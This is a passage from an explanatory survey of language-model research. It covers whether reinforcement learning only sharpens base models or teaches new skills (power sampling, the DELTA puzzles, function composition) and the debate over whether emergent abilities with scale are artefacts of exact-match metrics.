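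They also took 29 GSM8K problems that another small base model had got wrong and its trained version had got right. They sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, and it solved all 29. This fits elicitation, but the test was easy. The base model had originally failed in a single attempt, always choosing its most probable next token. When it sampled its answers instead, it was right 23.5% of the time on average.

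### Sharpening without a reward

If reinforcement learning only makes a base model's better responses more common, a cleverer way of sampling might achieve the same without any training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete response to a power α and rescales the results:

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{base}}(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

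With α = 4, the value the researchers used, three responses with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% end up at about 87%, 11% and 2%. The formula resembles the exact solution of the RLHF objective but has no reward term. It favors the responses that are already most probable under the base model.

Low-temperature sampling, which is more common and takes less compute, raises the probability of each next token to a power instead. The results can be very different. Suppose a model starts with "Let" 40% of the time and then always writes the same solution. The other 60% of the time, it starts with "So" and writes one of two solutions, each equally often. The solution that starts with "Let" is the most probable complete response, and power sampling with α = 4 chooses it 61% of the time. Low-temperature sampling with the same exponent starts with "So" 84% of the time, because it doesn't account for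 the tokens that follow.

Nobody can compute the sum over all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximated the result by repeatedly rewriting parts of a response and tending to keep the more probable versions. This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Power sampling raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on MATH-500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after GRPO. Low-temperature sampling alone reached 69.0%, so much of the gain did not require the repeated rewriting. On programming problems, which the GRPO training had not covered, power sampling scored 57.3% and GRPO 53.7%.

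Researchers disagree about why this works. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that the samplers do not come close to the power distribution with a realistic amount of computing. A simpler method, which generates several responses at once and periodically keeps only the most probable partial responses, gave largely the same gains. When they trained a model to match the power distribution much more closely, the benefits were inconsistent.

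*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) seems to contradict this, reporting that power sampling consistently beat a method that picks the most probable of 32 finished responses. But Talwar and colleagues' method selected while responses were still being generated, so both results may be right. Either way, a base model's more probable responses are more often correct, and a sampler can find them without a reward.

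Power sampling is no longer enough on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues found that it recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500, depending on the model. On AIME it gave no consistent improvement over ordinary sampling, and it raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12% to 22%. Their limit on response length may have contributed.

A mathematical result from Talwar and colleagues helps explain the difference. Power sampling's target is the exact solution of the usual reinforcement learning objective when the reward is the base model's own log-probability. In effect, power sampling is reinforcement learning with the model's confidence as the reward. Confidence is a good guide to correctness on easier problems, but often not on harder ones. When it isn't, an automatic check provides information that the base model's probabilities lack.

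### What a probability of zero rules out

In *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025), Lv, Sun and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that RLHF can amplify abilities the base model has but cannot create new ones. They define a model as capable of answering a question if it gives the correct answer a probability above zero, and the exact solution to the RLHF objective leaves a probability of zero at zero.

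The mathematics is correct, but it rules out very little. No text has a probability of exactly zero in a language model, so by this definition any base model can already prove every theorem whose proof is short enough for it to write. Sampling settings can reduce some probabilities to zero. Yue and colleagues, for instance, sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. But changing those settings requires no training.

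The argument would be more informative if "zero" meant "too small to be useful," but then its conclusion would no longer follow. If a solution depends on 40 successive choices and the base model gets each one right half the time, it will find the whole solution about once in a trillion attempts. If training raises the success rate for each choice to 95%, the model will solve the problem 13% of the time. The base model could already make each choice correctly, and training only changed the probabilities. But nobody could in practice have obtained the solution by sampling the base model, so by any practical definition the trained model has a new ability.

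It is harder to tell whether training could get that far, since a response that the model never samples never earns a reward. The exact solution doesn't settle this, because it treats each response separately and assumes a KL penalty, which Yue and colleagues left out of their main training runs. In real training, learning from one problem also changes the responses to others. In Yue and colleagues' runs, 150 steps of training on 2,000 problems raised pass@1 on the 821 new problems from 10.2% to 25.1%.

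A model might therefore practise the 40 choices on shorter problems it sometimes solves, and later combine them on a problem it had never solved. The gains on those 821 problems don't show that this happens, because the base model could already solve most of them within 256 attempts. Testing this requires tasks the base model never solves.

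## The case that reinforcement learning can add new skills

To test whether reinforcement learning can add a skill, researchers need tasks that a model's earlier training almost certainly didn't cover. The model should fail at them across many attempts before reinforcement learning and succeed afterwards. It should also succeed on problems it didn't practise, since otherwise it may only have memorised answers. A higher pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, is not enough. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) treats a model's range as wider only if, given the same large number of attempts, the model can solve problems it used to miss.

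### Puzzles in an invented language

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a set of programming tasks called DELTA to meet these conditions. Some of the tasks come from Manufactoria, a 2010 online game in which players design factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape, which is a row of colours such as blue, red, red. A factory has two kinds of parts. A puller removes the first colour on the tape and sends the robot to a next step that depends on that colour. A painter adds a colour to the end of the tape. The factory accepts a robot by sending it to the exit.

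The original game is visual, and its published solutions existed only as images on old websites. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for describing factories and wrote new puzzles for it, so neither the language nor the puzzles could have appeared in any model's training data.

The main experiment used a family of puzzles called HAS, in which the factory must accept any tape that contains a given run of colours, such as blue-red-red-red. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, has 4 billion parameters and had already gone through post-training, so it was not strictly a base model. The prompt explained the language and gave one short example, but the model solved none of the HAS problems within 128 attempts.

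In one failed answer that Sun and colleagues print, the model sensibly planned to keep track of how much of the pattern had matched so far. But its factory rejected the robot at the first mismatch instead of looking further along the tape. It would have rejected blue-blue-red-red-red, which contains the pattern and which the model's explanation listed as accepted. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote a factory that treated the second blue as a possible new start of the pattern and carried on.

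### From no successes to nearly all

With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem when every attempt at it fails. Each training step in this experiment used 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, or 768 attempts. If one attempt in a million succeeded, a success would occur about once in 1,300 steps. When Sun and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to programs that passed every test and 0 to the rest, the model made no progress.

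They therefore started with partial credit, setting the reward to the share of tests a program passed. Failed attempts now earned different rewards, so training could favour the better ones. Partial credit stopped helping after about 100 steps, when fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test. It can be a poor guide to a full solution. For example, a program that rejects every robot passes all the tests in which the tape lacks the pattern.

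At that point they switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the trained model solved all of the HAS test problems.

Sun and colleagues call this grokking, a sudden rise in performance after long training with little visible progress. Researchers first used the term for small networks that memorised their training examples early and learned to handle new ones much later. In DELTA, by contrast, the model failed on the training problems too until the rise.

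Some of the suddenness follows from simple arithmetic. If a share p of attempts succeeds and each success earns 1, the covariance formula for the spread of a trait gives

$$\Delta p = s\,p\,(1-p)$$

for an idealised step of size s. Growth at p = 0.01% is then about 2,500 times slower than at p = 50%. GRPO's real updates are more complicated, but a success rate can multiply many times over while its graph still looks flat. The plateau therefore doesn't mean that the model learned nothing for 450 steps and then had an insight.

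Practice on related puzzles, like partial credit, can get a model past the zero-success problem. In another run, the model practised first on simpler Manufactoria puzzles and then on puzzles about matching longer colour patterns, after which it mastered HAS almost completely. When the middle stage instead treated the colours as binary digits and required comparing numbers, the model's success rate on HAS stayed low. The two middle stages were about equally difficult, so the practice problems apparently have to resemble the target.

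Partial credit also failed on a harder family, PREPEND, in which the factory must put new colours at the front of the tape, although painters add colours only at the end. One solution is to mark the end of the tape, paint the new colours after the mark, and then move every original colour round behind them. The model's partial credit rose a little, but it never wrote a program that passed every test.

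### Where the training carried over

The HAS test problems were new to the model but of the same kind as those it had practised. To see whether training carries over more widely, Sun and colleagues trained the same starting model on a different task, writing programs that predict where a bouncing object will be at a given time. They used 6,000 basic problems, each with one complication, such as a rotating container, gravity or several objects. The model could already solve some of these, so the researchers used the all-or-nothing reward throughout. Success on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200.

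| Test problems | Solved after training |
|---|---|
| New problems at the basic level | 70–85% |
| Easy level (harder than basic) | 50–75% |
| Medium level | 15–50% |
| Hard level | under 10% |
| Two complications at once | 60–70% |
| Special cases in which the motion repeats exactly | near 0% |

Before training, the model had solved almost none of the problems with two complications, and its training included no such combinations. Training did not help with the repeating cases, which call for a different kind of solution. DELTA's two strongest results are the change from complete failure to mastery, which comes from Manufactoria, and the evidence of wider transfer, which comes from the bouncing objects.

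Combining skills seems harder in mathematics than in programming. *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier benchmark from an overlapping group of researchers, trained models separately on each skill in a pair. The models often solved more than 69% of the problems that needed one skill, but in almost all cases they failed when a problem needed both. Sun and colleagues suggest that a program can handle two complications by merging two pieces of code, whereas a mathematical problem may require a new idea about how the skills fit together.

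### Combining known functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied combination more directly. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "hello" into "helo". Another adds the reversed string to the end, so applying it next turns "helo" into "helooleh".

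Yuan and colleagues first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does. The model solved examples with the definitions provided, then trained on its correct solutions with the definitions removed. In the second stage, they gave it only the functions' names. They divided the functions into two sets, used one for training, and tested the model on combinations of functions from the other.

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
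|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Imitating its own correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on combinations also raised the model's accuracy on four-function problems from about 1% to 15%, although its training had never combined more than two functions.

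The advantage on hard problems grew with more attempts. On five-function problems, the model trained on both single functions and pairs led its starting model by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 points with around 1,000. On problems with one or two functions, the gap shrank as attempts increased, as Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. The same trained model can therefore seem to have gained a skill or only become more reliable, depending on the problems in the test.

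Learning to combine functions also helped the model with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning on strings alone, its accuracy on three-number puzzles was 35%, compared with 17% without that training. This worked only if the model had already learned the basics of Countdown, and a version that hadn't failed completely.

### Whether a combination is a new skill

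Yuan and colleagues count a combination of existing skills as a new skill, citing a 1982 theory of how people build skills out of simpler ones. A stricter standard would be hard to defend, because every program combines existing instructions and every proof combines known kinds of steps. If combinations never counted, hardly anyone could learn a new skill after childhood.

The model may have had this skill before the experiment began. The first stage trained it on about 116,000 examples that each involved a single function, which may have taught it to stop after one. On three-function problems, more than half of its failures came from ignoring the combination. Reinforcement learning may have worked partly by removing a habit that the experiment had created. If that were the whole explanation, imitating correct answers to two-function problems should have removed the habit too, but it raised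 accuracy on those problems to only 15%.

Results from 2026 are mixed. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand (2026) tested models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on writing programs out of simple operations. They found that the models learned to combine operations during the imitation stage. A handful of examples that allowed no shortcut was enough to teach this, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts had no effect. Reinforcement learning preserved the ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations.

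This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result, possibly in part because the tasks differ. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used the same string functions as Yuan and colleagues and found that reinforcement learning substantially improved accuracy at several depths of combination, but the imitation stage had already supplied worked examples of combinations. The result therefore supports the claim that reinforcement learning can extend the skill of combining functions, but not that it can create it.

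The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can create new skills comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). They trained a model from scratch on chains of simple symbol-rewriting steps, so they knew everything it had seen and could check each step it wrote. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer first made the single steps more reliable. The model then began to merge several steps into one valid larger step and reused these larger steps on other problems. It solved new problems that the model before reinforcement learning rarely solved, even with far more attempts.

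Training the model to imitate its own successful answers helped at first and then levelled off, because the model produced many invalid shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar advantage for reinforcement learning when training Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model found compressed solutions that the starting model rarely found in 1,024.

Combining parts should count as a new skill if the trained model can do it with parts it has never combined before, and if the model it started from could not do so within a practical number of attempts. Abdulsalam and colleagues' results nearly meet both conditions. Yuan and colleagues' results also fit, subject to the reservation about the single-function training.

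### Partial credit, 128 attempts and artificial tasks

A sceptic can object that partial credit gave the model information from the designers. With ten tests, an all-or-nothing reward has two possible values, while partial credit has eleven. Someone also had to write tests on which a half-right program scores better than a useless one, and decide when to switch rewards. These are good reasons not to say that the model discovered the skill unaided. But neither reward included a correct program, so the designers did not give the model the solution.

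The failures before training don't prove that the starting model lacked the ability. Zero successes in 128 attempts at one problem are compatible with a success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Over 100 test problems, 12,800 failures lower the limit on the average success rate to about 0.02%. A model with that success rate would still have an 86% chance of solving a problem within 10,000 attempts. A prompt with a more relevant example program might also have helped the starting model. Still, training took the model from succeeding extremely rarely, if ever, to solving nearly every new HAS problem.

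The objection that these tasks are artificial is harder to answer, because being artificial is what makes them new to the model. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their string functions may not capture the complexity of ordinary reasoning. *Composition-RL* (2026) tested combination on more ordinary problems, joining two so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40% to 69% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 78% for a 30-billion-parameter model. But the comparison models, trained without pairs, already solved many of these chains, so the result is better evidence of improvement than of a new skill.

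*MATH-Beyond* (2025) collected math problems that base models had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved only a modest share, while models trained to imitate a stronger model's long solutions solved many more. The two groups had different training setups, so the comparison is rough.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also began with problems that a model had never solved, in this case within 256 attempts. Some became solvable during reinforcement learning, but a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. Luck could explain part of both changes. If a model solves a problem 0.2% of the time, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts and a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256, even if the model hasn't changed. Luck is a less likely explanation for the result of a second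 experiment, in which restricting training to problems with no successes in eight attempts raised the total number solved within 256 attempts above the base model's.

ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu and colleagues, tested whether much longer reinforcement learning expands what a model can do. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL as evidence that longer training can have this effect, based on two-dimensional letter puzzles where the base model did poorly. They add that such evidence often comes from training on large mixtures of tasks, which makes it hard to tell how the model acquired a new strategy. This is one reason they built DELTA.

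### What decides between sharpening and acquisition

The same algorithm can make a model's existing good responses more common, which is called sharpening, or teach it new skills. Which of these happens seems to depend most on the difficulty of the practice problems. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved success within 128 attempts only when the original text training had not covered the task heavily and the practice problems were at the edge of the model's ability. The base model can already solve easier problems if it gets enough attempts, and it earns no reward on much harder ones. This would explain why Yue and colleagues, who tested models on familiar mathematics and programming, saw little beyond sharpening.

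The model also needs suitable material to build on. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do arithmetic with arbitrary symbols in place of numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. Working forwards suited one kind of problem, and working backwards suited the other. The imitation stage taught the model one or both methods, and reinforcement learning then trained it on longer problems.

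When the imitation examples included only one method, accuracy levelled off at 50–60%. When they included both, it rose to at least 95%, mainly because the model learned which method to use for which problem. Reinforcement learning never produced a method that was missing from the examples. Abdulsalam and colleagues likewise found that new strategies depended on whether the original training had organised the simple steps into procedures that reinforcement learning could later compress.

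For a model to learn a new skill, the reward and the practice problems have to favour that skill. Yuan and colleagues' model learned to combine functions only when its training problems required it. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that practice on the separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks. Some combinations remain difficult even when models practise them. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found that, in Countdown, models learned expressions that divide the calculation evenly between the two sides before they learned lopsided ones, and stayed weak on those with most of the calculation on the right-hand side.

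Short experiments can end before a model acquires a new skill. In the Manufactoria run, the model still had almost no success 400 steps after the switch to the all-or-nothing reward. In Du and colleagues' study, about 86% of the strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps, but most of the gain in reasoning came from longer training. Training had seemed to plateau only because the schedule kept shrinking the updates, and progress resumed when they kept the update size constant. But longer training also carries risks. In another family of Manufactoria problems, a model's high success rate collapsed when Sun and colleagues kept training it.

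## Abilities that appear suddenly with scale, and the argument that the metric creates them

A model can also do more than smaller models would lead people to predict. Developers often train a family of models that differ mainly in size. When the smaller ones improve steadily with size, developers can estimate what a larger one will do before paying to train it. That estimate misses any ability that the smaller models showed no sign of.

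A large model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, is easy to estimate because it falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data and computing power. Researchers call such curves scaling laws. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out that performance on a particular task can still change abruptly. They compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day. A scaling law describes an average over a huge range of text, and any one task is a tiny part of that range.

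### What counts as an emergent ability

The usual definition of an emergent ability comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). Under this definition, an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. On a graph of performance against model size, the curve stays near chance up to some threshold and then rises well above chance. This definition is much narrower than the sense in which every ability a neural network learns is emergent.

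The definition combines absence, presence, suddenness and unpredictability, each of which is less precise than it sounds. Absence means performance close to guessing, which is 25% on a test with four options per question. Absence also needs a minimum model size. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a later reply to critics, Wei accepted that a model with one or two parameters would perform at random on most tasks, so nearly every ability would count as absent in small enough models.

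An ability counts as present when a model performs well above guessing, even if it is far from mastering the task. Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, though a model of that size got 8% of the additions right.

The model size at which an ability appears depends on the model family and the training method, so it is not a fixed property of the ability. Training on written instructions at first helped only models with about 68 billion parameters or more. Other researchers soon got a similar effect with 11 billion, and InstructGPT followed instructions well with 1.3 billion.

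How sudden an ability looks depends partly on how people draw the graph. The horizontal axis usually shows model size on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the size by the same amount. Some critics argued that this scale creates the jump, but Wei replotted results from an arithmetic test on a linear scale and still found a jump between 7 and 13 billion parameters.

Wei and colleagues infer that these abilities can't be predicted from small models because small models show no sign of them. If every small model scores at the level of guessing, extending the trend predicts that larger models will too. That inference holds only if the score is the best available evidence about the small models, and some other measurement might show that they were already improving.

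### Three-digit addition and the list of 137

The best-known example is addition in GPT-3. OpenAI's report on the model, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), describes a test of 2,000 random problems for each kind of arithmetic. The prompt included some solved examples, and an answer counted only if it was exactly right. Ganguli and colleagues summarised the results for three-digit addition:

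| Parameters | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Under 6 billion | under 1% |
| 13 billion | 8% |
| 175 billion | 80% |

The largest model had probably not memorised the answers. OpenAI searched the model's training data for the 2,000 addition problems and found only 17 of them. The model also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was attempting the calculation. It solved about a quarter of four-digit problems and about a tenth of five-digit ones.

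Other model families showed similar patterns. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, barely above chance, while the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. A Google model with 68 billion parameters solved 6% of a set of programming problems, and a version with about twice as many parameters solved 13%. The two previous tenfold increases in size had produced very small gains.

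Experts also misjudged what more scale would do. GPT-3 performed at chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and suggested a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that redesign.

Wei's blog post *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists all the examples he could find. Most came from MMLU and BIG-Bench, according to The Decoder's *Hidden abilities of large language models*. BIG-Bench has more than 200 tasks, contributed by about 450 researchers. For the BIG-Bench part of the list, two of Wei's co-authors looked at the results for each task and agreed on which ones jumped. They didn't set a numerical rule for "near-random" because they thought any rule would be subjective too.

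They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. Analogies and social reasoning ranked high, while arithmetic and mathematics ranked fairly low, although they include the most famous example of emergence.

Few of these families included enough sizes to show how sudden a jump was. GPT-3's two largest versions have 13 and 175 billion parameters, a thirteenfold difference, and Gopher's have 7 and 280 billion, a fortyfold difference. Even an ability that grew steadily would seem to jump between sizes that far apart.

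### How steady progress can produce a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo of Stanford University argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. For tasks such as arithmetic, the argument runs as follows:

1. As models grow, their chance p of getting each token of an answer right rises smoothly.
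2. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if all L tokens of the answer are right.
3. If the tokens are independent, the share of fully correct answers is therefore about p to the power L.
4. This number stays near zero while p is low and climbs steeply once p is high.
5. So the score can jump even though nothing in the models changed abruptly.

| Chance of getting each token right | Wrong tokens in a 5-token answer, on average | All 5 tokens right | All 20 tokens right |
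|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.5 | 0.2% | almost never |
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 8% | 0.004% |
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 59% | 12% |
| 0.97 | 0.15 | 86% | 54% |

Raising p from 0.3 to 0.6 adds about 8 percentage points to the score on five-token answers, and raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 51. The average number of wrong tokens falls by 1.5 both times. With 20-token answers, the score starts to rise at a higher p and climbs more steeply.

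Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to scaling laws. Suppose the loss per token on the task falls as a power of the number of parameters N, with a positive constant c and a negative constant α:

$$\text{loss}(N) = \left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha}, \qquad p = e^{-\text{loss}(N)}, \qquad \text{accuracy} \approx p^{L} = e^{-L\,\times\,\text{loss}(N)}$$

The negative logarithm of the accuracy is L times the loss, so under these assumptions anyone who can predict the loss can also predict the accuracy, including the point at which it becomes noticeable.

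Small tests can hide the early part of the rise. A model with p = 0.3 solves about one in 400 five-token problems. It has a 78% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 problems, in which case the graph would show no ability.

Multiple-choice questions need a separate explanation, because choosing an option can take a single token. Their scoring has a built-in threshold, since an answer is marked either right or wrong. Suppose a question has two options and the probability a model gives the correct one rises from 0.45 to 0.55 as models grow. The correct option becomes the more probable one, so the score on that question goes from 0 to 1, while a measure such as the squared error of the probability falls only from 0.30 to 0.20. If many questions cross the threshold at about the same model size, the whole test score jumps.

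GPT-3's results for three-digit addition are compatible with the argument. If the three digits of an answer are independent, accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% on whole answers correspond to 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. Per-digit accuracy then rises by about 19 percentage points per doubling of model size between 6 and 13 billion parameters, and by about 13 points per doubling after that, with no sign of a sudden acceleration. But this calculation assumes that the digits are independent without testing it, and the models under 6 billion parameters may have scored well below 1%.

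The same arithmetic can explain why a prompting method starts to work only when models reach a certain size. Wei and colleagues note that asking for written-out reasoning beat asking for a direct answer only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a small model gets each step right 80% of the time. It reaches the correct answer by reasoning 11% of the time, so it does better answering directly if its direct answers are right 20% of the time. A large model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds 60% of the time by reasoning, compared with, say, 30% by answering directly.

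### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy on the longer answers jumped suddenly as the models grew. They then rescored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct each one. On that measure, performance improved smoothly with size.

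They also kept exact match and gave the models many more problems. Every model, including the smallest, then scored above chance. Each extra token in the answer multiplied accuracy by about the same fraction, as the formula predicts. This second result is more important than the first because it shows that the small models had some ability even when scored by exact match.

Schaeffer and colleagues next surveyed published results from BIG-Bench, because they could not run most of the other models themselves. If jumps were a property of models and tasks, they should appear under most reasonable metrics. The survey found possible jumps under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics. In the examples that Wei's co-authors had labelled by hand, over 92% of the jumps occurred under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that counts only the model's top option.

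To flag possible jumps in the survey, they divided the total change in performance across model sizes by the typical change from one size to the next. Five models that score 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80% get a value of 4, and five that score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 80% get a value of 80. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* that the cut-off of 100 was too strict. The second set of models would fall below it, although most people would call their improvement sudden. The objection has some merit, but it doesn't affect the hand-labelled examples, which involved no cut-off and appeared under only 4 of the 39 metrics.

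More seriously, the survey counts metrics without showing how widely BIG-Bench used each one. Some of the 39 metrics, such as several scores for gender bias, suit very few tasks. If most tasks used exact match or multiple choice, most jumps would appear under those metrics whatever their cause. Schaeffer and colleagues reply in part that BIG-Bench often scored the same task in several ways. They also found that apparent jumps by Google's LaMDA models on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities.

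Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported this before. One experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to rebuild it. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when the researchers instead counted the images rebuilt with an error below a chosen limit, the networks seemed to acquire the ability all at once. In other experiments, networks had to classify several handwritten characters without a mistake, and measured performance again rose steeply with size. These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but they can't show that one did so in any particular language model.

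Chance may also explain some reported jumps. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and results from about ten model families, which makes up to 88,000 combinations. Some of them would probably show a leap through noise alone. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some reported emergent abilities seem to be mirages, but not that emergent abilities are impossible.

### Whether progress on each token is smooth

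Scaling laws describe the average loss over all kinds of text, so the argument's first premise does not follow from them. A model's chance of getting the next digit of a sum right could jump while that average barely changed. The premise therefore needs separate evidence for each task.

In 2022, before the dispute began, Wei and colleagues warned that scoring by exact match might make many small improvements look like a jump. They measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks that they considered emergent, and on all six it improved among small models whose accuracy was still close to random. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues, because the small models were getting better in a way that the usual scores did not measure.

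The same measurements also count against the argument that the metric creates these jumps. On the tasks in which models write an answer, the loss began to fall faster at about the model size where accuracy rose sharply. In his reply to critics, Wei points to one of these tasks, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, where the loss curve has a large kink that would have been hard to predict. The loss is a continuous measure, so scoring answers as either right or wrong can't have produced that kink.

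Wei and colleagues also make a weaker objection. They rescored three tasks with metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the words in an answer with those in a reference answer, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that a metric can give partial credit and still be far from smooth. Standard BLEU scores matching runs of one to four words separately and multiplies the results, so an answer with no matching four-word run scores zero, even if it is a perfect three-word answer. In their simulations, raising the error rate per token from 5% to 10% made the ROUGE score fall sharply.

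Wei also points to tasks on which performance gets worse as models grow and then suddenly improves. Steady progress can't produce this pattern under the formula, because p to the power L always rises when p rises. Either the models' underlying performance fell for a while, or something other than exact match is distorting the score.

Multiple-choice tests have produced conflicting results. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on MMLU and a similar Chinese test, performance rose sharply once loss fell to a certain level, whether measured by accuracy or by the Brier score. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), Anthropic researcher Alex Tamkin praised the Stanford paper's treatment of tasks with several steps but said that jumps persist in the literature even for single-step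 predictions and continuous metrics.

### Whether the formula fits real answers

The formula treats errors on different tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. Failing to carry a 1 may make only one digit wrong, while misreading the problem may make them all wrong. If the tokens in an answer were always all right or all wrong, the chance of a fully correct answer would be p, and exact match would add no jump. For five tokens with p = 0.6, accuracy would be 60% instead of the 8% the formula gives.

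Part of this problem disappears if p means the chance of getting a token right when all the earlier ones were right, because the probability of a fully correct answer is always the product of these chances. But the formula also assumes that p is the same for every token and every problem. Suppose that half the problems are easy, with p = 0.9, and half are hard, with p = 0.3. Using the average p of 0.6, the formula predicts that the model will solve about 8% of five-token problems, but it actually solves about 30%.

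Real accuracy curves should therefore tend to be gentler than the formula suggests, and the paper's appendix acknowledges that one of its approximations isn't rigorous. Still, accuracy in the GPT-3 tests fell with answer length in roughly the predicted way, so the formula seems good enough for arithmetic. That gives little reason to trust it for tasks such as writing an essay, where no single string of tokens is correct.

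### Whether partial credit measures the right thing

Many users don't care about partial credit. Wei gives the example of asking ChatGPT for 15 + 23. The correct answer is 38, and 37 may be closer to it than −2.591, but neither is useful. He thinks any rule for giving them partial credit would be arbitrary. Since researchers try to improve whatever they measure, he also thinks they should measure what people want.

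Edit distance shows how arbitrary a metric can be. If each digit is a token, the answers 379 and 978 to 100 + 278 earn the same credit because each has one wrong digit, although 379 is off by 1 and 978 is off by 600. Koyejo told Quanta Magazine that the group wanted to know how well a model predicts the first digit, then the second, then the third. Scoring each digit is a good way to track a model's progress, but a poor way to decide whether to trust its arithmetic.

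Schaeffer and colleagues mostly agree that the right metric depends on its purpose. They recommend continuous metrics for forecasting, and say that people who prefer exact match need large tests to see what small models can do. They also accept that the best metric may depend on human preferences, which could have a threshold. The objection to partial credit doesn't affect their finding that the smallest GPT-3 models scored above chance on exact match.

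Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the sudden appearance of abilities to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump increases gradually, but her chance of clearing the hurdle increases sharply. If her aim is to get over the hurdle, whether she clears it is a reasonable metric. Much useful work is similar, because it takes many steps and one mistake can ruin the result.

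The word "mirage" is misleading for tasks like addition, because the jump in exact-match accuracy is a real change in how often the model gives a usable answer. Under the metric argument, this jump is not evidence of an equally sudden change inside the model. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise concludes that the mathematical form of a metric can't settle the matter, which also depends on what the metric means for mastery of the task.

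### Absent, abrupt and unpredictable

People who call an ability emergent often treat three claims as one: that smaller models lack it, that it appears abruptly, and that nobody could have predicted it. The metric argument affects each claim differently.

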